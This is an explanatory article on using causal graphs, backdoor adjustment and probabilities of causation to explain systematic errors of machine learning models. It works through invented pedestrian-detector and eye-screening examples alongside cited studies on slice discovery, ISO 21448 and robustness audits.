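# Causal models for explaining systematic errors of machine learning systems

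## What is a systematic error, and what does a causal graph add to its description?

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect inputs together with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The result is called a model. Every model makes mistakes, and they often cluster. For example, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes how classifiers of skin lesions do noticeably worse on darker skin, which is underrepresented in their training data. A systematic error is one that, like this one, recurs under identifiable conditions rather than at random.

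A causal model helps explain why an error recurs. It shows which circumstances affect which others and which affect the error, so an investigator can work out how the error rate would change if one circumstance changed and everything else worked as before. The approach goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in 1921, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, and books by Judea Pearl and by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines shaped much of its present form.

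Mistaking the cause of an error can lead to the wrong fix. A company that believes its detector misses stop signs in snow may send cars out to film more snow, or hold the product back wherever it snows. If snow is not the cause, the company has wasted the effort, and the retrained model may even get worse on other inputs, as Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023).

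### Errors that recur

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from measurement. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high every morning has a systematic error. If its reading also varies by a few hundred grams when someone steps off and on again, that variation is random error. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. Its causes can be known or unknown, and a correction can compensate for it once the error itself is known.

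With machine learning the repetition is usually of another kind. Testers seldom show a detector the same photograph a thousand times. They show it a thousand photographs that have something in common, darkness for instance, and compare the share of errors among them with the share overall. Researchers call a group of inputs on which a model does badly an error slice. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding such slices in object detection, states the traditional definition: a group S is an error slice if

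E[ℓ | S] − E[ℓ] > τ

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model was on one input, and E[ℓ] is its average. If a pedestrian detector's loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, its average loss is its miss rate. The analyst picks the threshold τ. Johnson and colleagues use the same test with accuracy in place of loss. With τ at 0.2, a group counts only if the model's accuracy on it is more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on all images of the same class.

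Establishing that a pattern exists takes more care than the formula suggests. Slice discovery algorithms sort a model's errors into clusters, and a person or another model then names what the members of each cluster share. Some clusters are noise, so Konforti and colleagues rank theirs by how consistently the model gives the members the same wrong answer and how close together the members lie. Johnson and colleagues showed 40 slices to 15 people, collected 180 descriptions of where an object detector was failing, and measured the detector on new images that matched each description. People who saw the algorithms' output gave correct descriptions more often than people who saw a small random sample of errors. But the number of images in a slice that matched the description had no significant association with whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same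 slice differently.

A cluster of missed stop signs may consist mostly of snowy ones, but it leaves out the snowy stop signs that the detector found. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) likewise reports that when a model fails on a slice found by an algorithm, it often does not fail on the complete group. The error rate therefore has to be measured on the whole group, including the correct detections, before there is a systematic error for a causal model to explain.

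A second usage needs keeping apart from this one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did repeat the same input. They put each question to language models (programs that produce text) at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from run to run, and trying again often gets rid of the failure. An error can vary in this way and still be systematic in the sense used here. Suppose a detector misses each distant pedestrian one time in three, and the ones it misses change from run to run. A miss on a single frame looks like chance, but the miss rate at a distance is reliably high. The findings of Hägele and colleagues are somewhat similar, because the inconsistency recurred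 under an identifiable condition. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of variance in their errors.

### A detector that fails at night

In an invented example used from here on, the makers of a pedestrian detector for cars test it on 20,000 video frames, half recorded by day and half at night. Each frame contains one pedestrian. The table gives the miss rates and the number of frames used to calculate each one.

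| | City | Highway | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5% of 8,000 | 30% of 2,000 | 10% of 10,000 |
| Night | 7% of 2,000 | 32% of 8,000 | 27% of 10,000 |

The detector misses 27% of pedestrians at night and 10% by day, a gap of 17 points. Over all frames it misses 18.5%, and on highways it misses 31.6%. With a threshold of 5 points above the overall rate, night and highway frames are both error slices. We can't use the definition of a slice to choose between them, or to decide whether darkness itself causes the misses at night or night frames just happen to come from difficult roads.

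The answer depends on how the frames came about. Say that a dispatcher first gives each car a route, and then sends the highway cars out mostly after dark, when traffic is thin. On highways pedestrians are far away and small in the image, which makes them hard to find at any hour. A structural causal model puts this story into equations. It is a set of variables, each of which a function computes from its direct causes and from noise, where noise stands for everything the model leaves out. Let Z be the road type, X the time of day and E the error:

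- Z = highway if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise city
- X = night if U₂ < 0.8 on a highway, or if U₂ < 0.2 in the city; otherwise day
- E = miss if U₃ < m(X, Z), otherwise hit

The three noise terms U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and m(X, Z) is the miss rate in the matching cell of the table. In the general notation that Yang and Bareinboim use in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, such a model consists of noise variables U, modelled variables V, functions F and a probability distribution P(U), and each function has the form

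vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of variable i.

People rarely know the equations in such detail, but they may know which variables appear in which equation. A causal graph records this with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The detector's graph has three arrows: road type → night, road type → miss, and night → miss. Omitted arrows are assumptions too. In this graph, night does not directly affect road type, and no two variables share a common cause outside the graph. It is often hard to tell whether a graph is right.

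The equations also define what it means to change one thing and leave the rest alone. The intervention do(X = night) replaces the second equation with the constant "night". Road types and the rule that turns road and light into misses stay the same. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow that points into X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous causal process, one that comes from outside the system, with no essential link to human action. For example, a volcanic cloud that darkened every road alike would count as an intervention.

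Observing a value and setting it can give different results. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an espresso machine. The gauge reading is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, but if someone breaks the gauge and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change. Similarly, P(E | X = night) is the miss rate among frames taken at night, while P(E | do(X = night)) is the miss rate if every frame were taken at night, each on the same road as before. The first is 27%. The second is not in the table but can be computed from it.

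### Closing the back door

Road type is a confounder in this graph, a common cause of the suspected factor and the error. It creates a second path between night and misses, night ← road type → miss. This is a backdoor path, a path between factor and error that starts with an arrow into the factor. Paths can run along arrows or against them, so a path can carry association without carrying causal influence. Even if darkness were harmless, night frames would contain more misses, because more of them are highway frames.

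Forney and Mueller (2022), in *Causal Inference in AI Education*, give the rules for when a path is open. In a chain A → B → C, and in a fork A ← B → C, association passes through B until the analyst holds B fixed. A collider, a common effect as in A → B ← C, works the other way round. The path is shut to begin with, and holding B fixed opens it, as does holding fixed some later effect of B. To isolate the effect of X on E, the analyst needs a set of variables Z that meets two conditions, together known as the backdoor criterion:

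1. no variable in Z is an effect of X, direct or indirect;
2. Z blocks every path between X and E that has an arrow into X.

The second condition removes the connections that the intervention would have cut. The first protects the influence of X itself, which runs through its effects, and keeps the analyst from opening new false paths further down. In the detector's graph, road type alone meets both. When a set meets them, the adjustment formula turns ordinary observed frequencies into the result of an intervention:

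P(E | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(E | x, z) P(z)

The first factor, P(E | x, z), is the error rate at time of day x on roads of type z. Within one road type, the dispatcher's habits can't make night look worse than day. The second factor, P(z), is that road type's share of all frames. Setting the time of day does not change the mix of road types, so day and night must be given the same shares. The sum over z combines the weighted error rates into one overall rate.

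Most of the work is in that second factor, as the formula for the raw miss rate makes plain:

P(E | x) = Σ_z P(E | x, z) P(z | x)

The raw and adjusted rates differ only in how they weight the road types. The raw rate weights each road type by its share of frames at that time of day, so it reflects the dispatcher's schedule. The adjusted rate uses each road type's share of all frames, and highways make up half of these. For night, the raw rate is 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 7% = 27%, and the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 7% = 19.5%. For day, the raw rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

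The gap has shrunk from 17 points to 2, because the other 15 came from the schedule. A night-vision camera that made darkness harmless and changed nothing else would lower the miss rate over the whole test from 18.5% to 17.5%, much less than one would expect from the raw figures. Highways add 25 points both day and night, so the makers should look there, though whether the fault lies with the detector or with its surroundings is a further question.

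Adjustment can also reverse a conclusion. In an example from Forney and Mueller, viewers click on one advertisement 81% of the time and on another 75%, but the second has the higher click rate among both young viewers (90% against 85%) and older viewers (70% against 65%). The first has the higher overall rate because it was shown mostly to young viewers, who click more on both. Adjusting for age gives click rates of about 75% for the first and 80% for the second.

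The method requires every combination of x and z to occur in the data. Without any night frames from the city, for example, P(E | x, z) cannot be estimated for that combination. The result will also be biased if an unrecorded common cause leaves a backdoor path open. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that the analyst does not have to measure the common cause itself if another recorded variable blocks the path. If the dispatcher picks highways for reasons that nobody wrote down, and those reasons affect the hour only through the choice of road, adjusting for the recorded road type is enough.

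### One miss and the miss rate

The analysis so far explains an error rate. Explaining why the detector missed the pedestrian in one particular frame is harder, and requires a counterfactual. According to Kaddour and colleagues, interventions concern a population, whereas a counterfactual concerns an individual case, with its own noise, after the fact. To answer a counterfactual question, the analyst infers from what happened which noise values the case could have had, changes the equation for the factor in question, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise.

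This requires more than the graph and the error rates, as the city frames show. The detector misses 7% of pedestrians there at night and 5% by day, and according to the graph, darkness causes the difference of 2 percentage points. If darkness never helps the detector, it made the difference in two of every seven night misses, since the detector would have missed the other five pedestrians by day as well. But the same rates would result if, out of every hundred pedestrians, the detector missed seven only at night and five others only by day, because of glare. Darkness would then have made the difference in every night miss. The equations given earlier imply two in seven because they compare the same noise term with a higher threshold at night, but other equations with the same graph and rates imply seven in seven.

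Collecting more frames will not settle which misses belong to the pattern of errors because, as Yang and Bareinboim note, no randomised experiment yields the probability that the same case would go wrong under one condition and right under the other. An engineer who can render the same scene both lit and dark can avoid this problem. An engineer who has only recorded frames can still explain the pattern, but should be cautious about attributing individual misses to it.

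### Adjusting for the wrong variable

Adjusting for every recorded variable is not prudent, as the detector's table shows. Suppose the dispatcher reverses the order of his decisions, first assigning each car to the day or the night shift and then sending most of the night cars to the highways. Every number in the table can stay the same, but the arrow in the graph now runs from night to road type. Road type has become a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect (night → road type → miss).

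There is no longer any backdoor path, so moving a car to the night shift raises its miss rate from 10% to 27%, mostly by putting it on a highway. An analyst who adjusts for road type out of habit will report 2 points and leave out the other 15. The 2 points correctly measure the effect of darkness on a given kind of road, which a camera engineer might well prefer to know. An operator who wants to know how much the night shift raises the miss rate overall needs the 17. Since the data are identical in the two stories, no statistical test on this table could determine which figure is the total effect of night.

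Controlling for a mediator can hide an effect completely. Forney and Mueller simulated athletes whose skill was twice their training intensity and whose performance was three times their skill, plus noise at each step. A regression of performance on training alone gave a coefficient of 6.00, the correct total effect. Adding skill to the regression reduced the coefficient on training to −0.01, because training affects performance only through skill, which the regression now held fixed.

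With a collider, the mistake is the opposite, and a variable that has no effect appears to be a cause. Suppose the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in any weather. Out of 1,000 frames, 100 show rain, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 of these and in 90 of the 900 dry ones. The engineers keep a review folder of every frame with a miss and, because they are short of rain footage, every frame with rain. The folder therefore contains 100 rainy frames, 10 of them misses, and 90 dry frames, all of them misses. Anyone who studies only the folder will find a miss rate of 10% in rain and 100% in dry weather, and may suspect that dry weather causes misses.

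Rain and misses both cause a frame to be in the folder, so the folder is a collider, and selecting on it creates the association between them. Adjusting for a collider in a regression has the same effect. In another simulation by Forney and Mueller, athletic performance and negotiating skill are unrelated, but both raise an athlete's salary. When the regression includes salary, the coefficient relating performance to negotiating skill is −1.00, as though better athletes were worse negotiators. When salary is left out, the coefficient is practically zero.

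Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable can bias a comparison even when the variable was settled before the suspected factor came into play. Suppose some cars have a service ticket on file from before the drive. The night-shift depot opens a ticket for every car, while the day depot opens one only for a car with an old camera. Old cameras miss more pedestrians, but the ticket itself has no effect on misses. Among the cars with tickets, the day cars all have old cameras and the night cars have a mix of old and new ones, so daylight looks worse than it is. The ticket is a collider between depot and camera age, and a comparison that ignored it would have been sound. The analyst can't tell this from the ticket's date or its correlation with misses, and has to know why the depots open tickets.

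## What does it mean to say that an error lies in the model or outside it?

The pedestrian detector's miss rate is 25 percentage points higher on highways than in the city, both by day and by night. Its makers can attribute this to the detector, because it does badly on small, distant figures, or to the highway, because pedestrians there appear small and distant. Both descriptions are true, and people who build and study such systems have proposed several ways to choose between them or avoid the choice.

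### Insufficiency and trigger

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when a car's camera works as designed and its software has no bugs. The standard describes the cause in two parts. A functional insufficiency is a shortcoming in the system's specification (the list of road signs the car must handle omits an uncommon one) or in its performance (a sensor's range is too short). A triggering condition is something specific in the driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. In an example from ISO, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

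The two definitions depend on each other. A technical limit counts as an insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour when some trigger activates it. A detector with a range of 50 metres would be insufficient in a highway car but might be adequate in a car-park shuttle. Every error the vocabulary covers has both an insufficiency and a trigger, so the vocabulary does not sort errors into those that come from the system and those that come from its surroundings.

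A trigger usually has several parts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that the trigger for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributed, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. An obstacle's colour changes the camera image but may not have contributed to the miss. Tests do not always separate these parts. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), a whole simulated layout counts as a triggering condition if the autonomous system violates a safety constraint at any moment of the run. This is easy to check, but if the layout contains clutter, a narrow passage and a hidden obstacle, an engineer still has to remove them in turn to learn which ones contributed to the violation.

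### From training data to a missed pedestrian

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, extends this vocabulary to neural networks, the most common kind of machine learning model, and adds what comes before the insufficiency and after the wrong output. His chain has four steps:

1. Limits in the training data, or in the architecture (the way engineers have laid out the network), cause an insufficiency in the trained model.
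2. An input acts as a triggering condition and uncovers the insufficiency.
3. The model produces a wrong output.
4. The system fails if later processing steps do not compensate for that output.

On a causal graph, the insufficiency and the input directly cause the wrong output. The wrong output and the weakness of the later processing directly cause the failure. Engineers can therefore intervene at several points. When a detector misses pedestrians because it generalises badly, Burton lists a balanced training set as a remedy before release and a comparison with other sensor data as a remedy on the road.

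Burton counts distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, among the causes of insufficiencies. This cause is hard to place inside the model, because a change in the world can create an insufficiency even if the network's parameters stay the same, much as a new road makes a map wrong. For false alarms caused by distribution shift, his table for a pedestrian detector gives no remedy at design time, only a check for unfamiliar inputs during operation.

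Burton also states what the system owes its users, in the form of a contract:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M_S(i))

The contract requires the output of the system M_S to satisfy the guarantees G for every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the environment. An error on an input outside A does not break the contract. If the makers of the pedestrian detector add daylight to A, its misses at night no longer break the contract, even though it detects no more pedestrians than before. Burton requires a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation.

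Even when the assumptions hold, a failure rate depends on both the model and the inputs it gets. The detector misses 18.5% of pedestrians when half the frames come from highways, but it would miss about 8% if highways made up a tenth of the frames and the dispatcher kept his habits. Burton warns that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as driving, so any measured rate is an approximation.

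### Errors that may not be defects

Burton's chain rests on the assumption that a wrong output reveals a shortcoming. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, cast doubt on this. In the best-known case, researchers changed a picture of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers first supposed that such networks had picked up random noise in their training images, which would make the error simply a defect of training.

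Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 counted against that explanation. Networks they trained only on adversarial images did well on new, natural images. When they stripped the training images of features that people cannot recognise, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. Those features evidently carried information about the right answer.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts this result but argues that a useful feature need not be a real property of the thing in the picture. It may be an artifact, which is neither noise nor necessarily a property we want to track. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light source is, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light. Similarly, when engineers approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves,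 the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there.

On a rival reading, the features are real and people lack the equipment to notice them. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. If the network is like these birds, its answer on the altered panda picture responds to something that is there, and counts as an error partly because people think the label should depend on something else. If the features are artifacts, like the flare, the error comes from both the image and the way the network processes it. Buckner does not decide between these readings for adversarial examples in general. He also thinks that what counts as an artifact depends partly on the investigator's purpose.

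Interventions can help to decide whether a pattern is an artifact. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where sunlight flickering between the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The pattern in his vision predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine with medicine would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if chemists could use a pattern that a network had found in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is not just an artifact. Buckner does not require such a test, since some sciences may have to do without interventions.

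The test is also limited as a way to explain errors, because it can show that a feature is real but not that a system should rely on it. Buckner mentions stop signs with specially designed stickers that recognition systems classify as yield signs. A car that drives through a junction because of such stickers needs repair whether or not the feature it relied on is real.

### Robustness to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, set aside what a feature is and look at what happens when conditions change. On their account, robustness is a causal relation between a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. To say that a model is robust, one has to add a domain, meaning the changes in question, and a tolerance, meaning how far the target may move. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

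d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain D

where d measures the distance between two values of the target and α is the tolerance. Take the detector's overall miss rate of 18.5% as the target. Setting the time of day to day or night for every frame gives 17.5% or 19.5%, a movement of one point, so with a tolerance of two points the detector is robust to the time of day. Setting the road type gives 5.4% for the city and 31.6% for highways, each 13.1 points away from 18.5%. With the same tolerance, the detector is not robust to road type.

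The definition makes a vague complaint about a fragile model testable. The user chooses the domain and tolerance, and Freiesleben and Grote say that this choice always depends on context. A domain that included every possible change would be of little use, because every model does worse under some conditions. Every condition in the chosen domain counts equally, however rare, so one bad case is enough to make a model fail.

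Robustness is also relative to the model's initial performance, so a detector that misses 90% of pedestrians everywhere is perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote accept this and hold that robustness is worth analyzing only for a model that already performs well enough under its training conditions. Their definition therefore can't be used by itself to determine how much error belongs to the model, only how much the error changes when someone changes something else.

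### Where the system ends

Whether an error lies in the model or outside it depends on where the boundary is drawn, and engineers draw it in different places. Burton distinguishes the trained model from the machine learning system, which also includes the training data, the architecture and the later processing. An unbalanced training set that causes errors is therefore outside the trained model but inside the system. ISO likewise distinguishes the wrong output of one element, such as the camera software, from hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. It also allows for weaknesses that do harm only in combination with weaknesses elsewhere.

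Moving the boundary can greatly change the error rate. Suppose a detector misses a third of distant pedestrians in each frame, and the car brakes if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of five successive frames. If the misses are independent from frame to frame, the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in 243, or 0.4%. If the detector misses the same third of pedestrians in every frame, the car fails to brake for 33% of them. The detector's error rate per frame is the same in both cases. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that, for detectors generally, braking later and harder can make up for a momentary miss, but a persistent miss may end in a collision.

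Language models that use tools raise the same question. If a network gets long multiplications wrong by itself but right with a calculator, whether the model can multiply long numbers depends on whether the calculator counts as part of it. If a search tool returns last year's price and the model repeats it, the distinction hardly matters to the customer who bought the product, but the error comes from outside the network and inside the larger system of network and tools.

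The car standard shows how hard it is to fix one boundary for all purposes. In a table of causes, ISO lists weather, misuse, attacks and the influence of roadside infrastructure as external factors. Yet the standard's introduction says that the evaluation of functional insufficiencies should also cover information from infrastructure, such as maps, if it can affect safety. This is reasonable because a car that relies on a wrong map without checking it contributes to the error, even though the map comes from outside the car. The introduction also says that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter when engineers evaluate a camera.

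How much error is intrinsic depends on which external factors are named, as well as on where the system's boundary is drawn. An intrinsic limit is the error that remains in a stated system when the named factors have favourable values. If the makers of the pedestrian detector name only darkness, they set every frame to day, and the remaining error is 17.5%. If they name only road type, they send every car into the city but leave the dispatcher's rule for day and night in place, and the remaining error is 5.4%. If they name both, it is 5%. They could also add dirty lenses, dark clothing and distance, until they were testing the detector only on a pedestrian standing five metres away at noon. The remaining error would then be close to zero, but nobody would learn much from it. Researchers who measure whether a language model has an ability face the same choice when they decide how much help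 to give it.

### Twenty points with two owners

Even when the boundary is fixed and the factors are named, there may be no correct way to divide the error between them. Freiesleben and Grote cite a field study from Thailand, published in 2020, of a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The model had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, but in the clinics it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. There may be no correct answer to how much of this problem was due to the model and how much to the lighting.

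The following error rates for two networks are invented:

| | Good light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2% | 22% |
| Network B | 2% | 2% |

A clinic uses network A in dim light and has an error rate of 22%. Replacing A with network B brings the rate down to 2%, so the network accounts for 20 percentage points. Keeping A and improving the light also brings the rate down to 2%, so the light accounts for 20 points. The two contributions add up to 40 points, but there are only 20 to explain.

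Starting from the opposite corner doesn't help. In a clinic with network B and good light, switching to A adds nothing, and dimming the light adds nothing. Each factor now seems to contribute zero, although together they add 20 points. The equation behind the table makes the reason plain:

error rate = 2% + 20% × N × L

where N is 1 for network A and 0 for B, and L is 1 for dim light and 0 for good. The 20 points belong to a product. Neither factor has a term of its own that could serve as its share.

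The pedestrian detector is different because the effects of its factors add. Highways raise the rate by 25 points at any hour and darkness raises it by 2 points on any road, so the 27-point difference between a city frame by day (5%) and a highway frame at night (32%) divides into 25 points from the highway and 2 from darkness. Dividing the difference into shares makes sense only when the effect of one factor doesn't depend on the value of the other.

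Statisticians often ask instead how much of the variation in errors each factor accounts for, but the answer describes the collection of clinics rather than the causes. If every clinic uses network A and half of them have dim light, the light accounts for all the variation between clinics. If every clinic has dim light and half of them use network A, the network accounts for all of it, even though the table of error rates is the same. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would split the 20 points evenly, but the even split comes from the rule and not from the table.

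Perhaps a good network ought to cope with dim light, but that would not show that the network contributed more of the 20 points than the dim light did. The car standard's terms put more of the fault on the system, since they call the system's part an insufficiency and the world's part merely a trigger. A manufacturer can usually change its product more easily than the weather, and the law may hold it responsible. These are good reasons for assigning duties, but they do not measure the network's contribution. A manufacturer can sometimes also change the conditions its product meets, for instance by having the car slow down in certain weather, a measure that Burton mentions.

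### Necessity, sufficiency and the effect of a change

An analyst who declines to assign shares of an error can still report something definite, most simply the effect of a stated intervention. If a tenth of a clinic's images are dim, its error rate with network A is 4%, and either switching to network B or installing better lamps would reduce it to 2%. The director can then compare the prices of the two changes. Neither effect is a share of the error, so it would be a mistake to add them together.

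Judea Pearl defined a set of probabilities that apply to particular errors, and *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* (2023) restates them. Let x be dim light and x′ good light, and let y be an error and y′ a correct answer. A subscript marks an intervention, so y′ with the subscript x′ means the answer would be correct if someone made the light good.

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(y′_{x′} | x, y). Given that the light was dim and the network erred, how likely is it that the network would have been right in good light?
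- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Given that the light was good and the network was right, how likely is it that dim light would have made it err?
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(y_x, y′_{x′}). How likely is it that a case would go wrong in dim light and right in good light?

All three concern what the same case would have done under another condition, so error rates alone generally give a range and not a single value. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), derive the range for situations without confounding:

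max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)]

Dividing both ends of the range for PNS by P(y | x) gives the range for PN, and dividing them by P(y′ | x′) gives the range for PS. Network A's error rate is 0.22 in dim light and 0.02 in good light, so PNS lies between 0.20 and 0.22. PN then lies between 0.20/0.22 and 0.22/0.22, or about 91% and 100%. PS lies between 0.20/0.98 and 0.22/0.98, or about 20% and 22%.

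The same calculation applies to the network, with x as network A, x′ as network B and the light dim throughout. The inputs are again 0.22 and 0.02, so the results are the same. Dim light and network A were each necessary for at least 91% of the errors. Both can be necessary for the same error, so these percentages, unlike shares of a total, can add up to more than 100. Neither factor was close to sufficient, because even network A in dim light gets 78% of the images right.

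The same formulas give a probability between 2/7 and 1 that darkness was necessary for the pedestrian detector's night misses in the city. The rival sets of equations implied these same two endpoints.

The analyst can often find the exact share of errors for which the network was necessary, rather than a range, because it is easy to run another network on a stored image. Suppose that out of 100 dim images, network A gets 22 wrong and network B gets 2 wrong. If B's two errors are among A's 22, network A was necessary for 20 of the 22, or 91%. If B errs on two other images, A was necessary for all 22. Running both networks on the same files shows which errors they share, provided that each always gives the same answer to the same image. The exact share is harder to find for the light, because someone has to photograph the same eye again under better lamps.

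When there is confounding, the range has to come from other data. *Probabilities of Causation* (2022) reviews bounds that combine experimental results with frequencies observed in ordinary use. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives bounds for variables with more than two values, which would suit a clinic with several levels of lighting.

Necessity suits someone looking back at errors that have already happened, and *Answering Causal Queries at Layer 3 with DiscoSCMs* notes that lawsuits often depend on it. Sufficiency suits someone looking ahead, such as a hospital manager who wants to know what will happen to correct diagnoses if the lamps fail. Both measures are comparisons with a stated alternative. Compared with network B, network A was necessary for nearly all the errors in dim light. If the only other network on the market had also erred on 22% of dim images, the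 lower bound on network A's necessity would be zero. If that network had erred on exactly the same images, buying it would have prevented none of the errors, while better lamps would still have prevented at least 91% of them.

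## Does a suspected factor cause the errors, or only accompany them?

A factor can correlate strongly with a model's errors without causing any of them. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, describes such a case in world models, which are programs that predict what will happen next in an environment. The models learned from recordings of several agents in small simulated worlds, such as two agents trying to pass each other in a narrow corridor. Before training, an algorithm searched the recordings for a causal graph of that world, and most of the models used the graph to weight their inputs. Ghosh pooled 1,240 training runs and found that models with worse graphs also made worse predictions when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways. The correlation between graph error and prediction error was +0.59.

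It would be natural to blame the graphs and look for a better algorithm to find them. But Ghosh had also made some recordings more random than others. At each step an agent acted at random with probability σ, and otherwise did what an expert would do:

P(action | state) = (1 − σ) × expert's choice + σ × random choice

Ghosh calls σ the intervention strength. When σ is near zero, the recordings contain only skilled play, in which the same moves nearly always accompany the same circumstances, so it is hard to tell whether the move or the circumstances caused a change in the world. Random moves break up these combinations, which helps the algorithm find the graph and, separately, helps the world model learn to predict.

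The study's causal graph therefore has two undisputed arrows, intervention strength → graph error and intervention strength → prediction error, and a third that is in question, graph error → prediction error. Even without the third arrow, the backdoor path graph error ← intervention strength → prediction error would make the two errors correlate. Intervention strength had a correlation of −0.75 with graph error and −0.48 with prediction error. When Ghosh held intervention strength fixed, the correlation between the two errors fell from +0.59 to −0.01.

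Two further checks support the same conclusion. One of the six model designs never receives a graph, so the quality of the graph can't affect its predictions. Yet its prediction errors had a correlation of +0.69 with the errors in the graphs that the algorithm had recovered from the same recordings. Ghosh also compared matched pairs of models that differed only in whether they received a graph. The graph did not significantly improve three designs and made a fourth worse.

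These checks matter because Ghosh's account of the main calculation is hard to follow. It describes the +0.59 as a correlation within groups of runs that have the same intervention strength. If so, intervention strength could not have produced the correlation. The design without a graph does not depend on this detail.

Graphs can still matter. When Ghosh deliberately corrupted them, the median error rose in all six groups of environments, by factors of 1.16 to 17.9. In one test where the models saw only part of the room, a design with a graph had about half the error of the design without one. Ghosh's evidence rules out only the claim that differences in quality among the recovered graphs explain the differences in prediction error. In one of the worlds, this is because the graph left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open at every intervention strength tested, so the model received most of the inputs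 whether the graph was good or mediocre.

### Working from recorded data

Ghosh could choose how random the recordings were, but someone who has only a folder of photographs has to rely on adjustment, which requires a graph of how the photographs came about. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem of taking photographs in poor light. A camera can keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. It can also open the aperture wider, which leaves less of the scene in focus, or raise the sensitivity of the sensor (the ISO setting), which adds noise. Dark scenes often call for all three. If a network does badly on photographs with a high ISO setting, the cause may therefore be the noise or the blur that tends to come with it.

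In the graph, lighting affects the camera settings, the settings affect the image, and the image affects whether the network is right. The path ISO ← lighting → exposure time → image → error is a backdoor path. Drenkow and colleagues want to know how much the network's accuracy M would change if every image had been taken with a factor V at one value rather than another:

effect of changing V from v to v′ = E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

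They first use the graph to find the variables W that need adjusting for. Then they train a second, simpler model μ to predict from V and W whether the network will be right. For every image in the collection, they ask μ for two predictions, one with V set to v and one with V set to v′, and leave W as it was. The average difference is the estimate:

estimated effect = (1/n) Σ [μ(w, v′) − μ(w, v)]

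This is the adjustment formula with a learned function in place of a table of error rates. The function can handle factors with many values, but it also returns a number for combinations that never occurred in the data, and that number is only an extrapolation.

Drenkow and colleagues tested the accuracy of the estimates on cases with known answers. They drew ten random graphs, each with five kinds of image damage such as noise, blur and low contrast, and damaged 50,000 ordinary photographs according to each graph. They then computed the true effects by intervening on each factor and generating the images again. For three image classifiers, the estimates from the first set of images differed from the true effects by less than one percentage point on average. The effects averaged about 5 points.

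The effect of one kind of damage depended heavily on what else was wrong with the images. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 by 29.1 points when it was the only damage. In two of the simulated settings where four other kinds of damage also occurred, it lowered accuracy by 7.0 and 12.4 points. One likely reason is that the classifier was already getting many of those images wrong, so there were fewer correct answers for the noise to turn into errors. Testing one kind of damage at a time, as is usual, would have greatly overstated the harm from noise in those settings.

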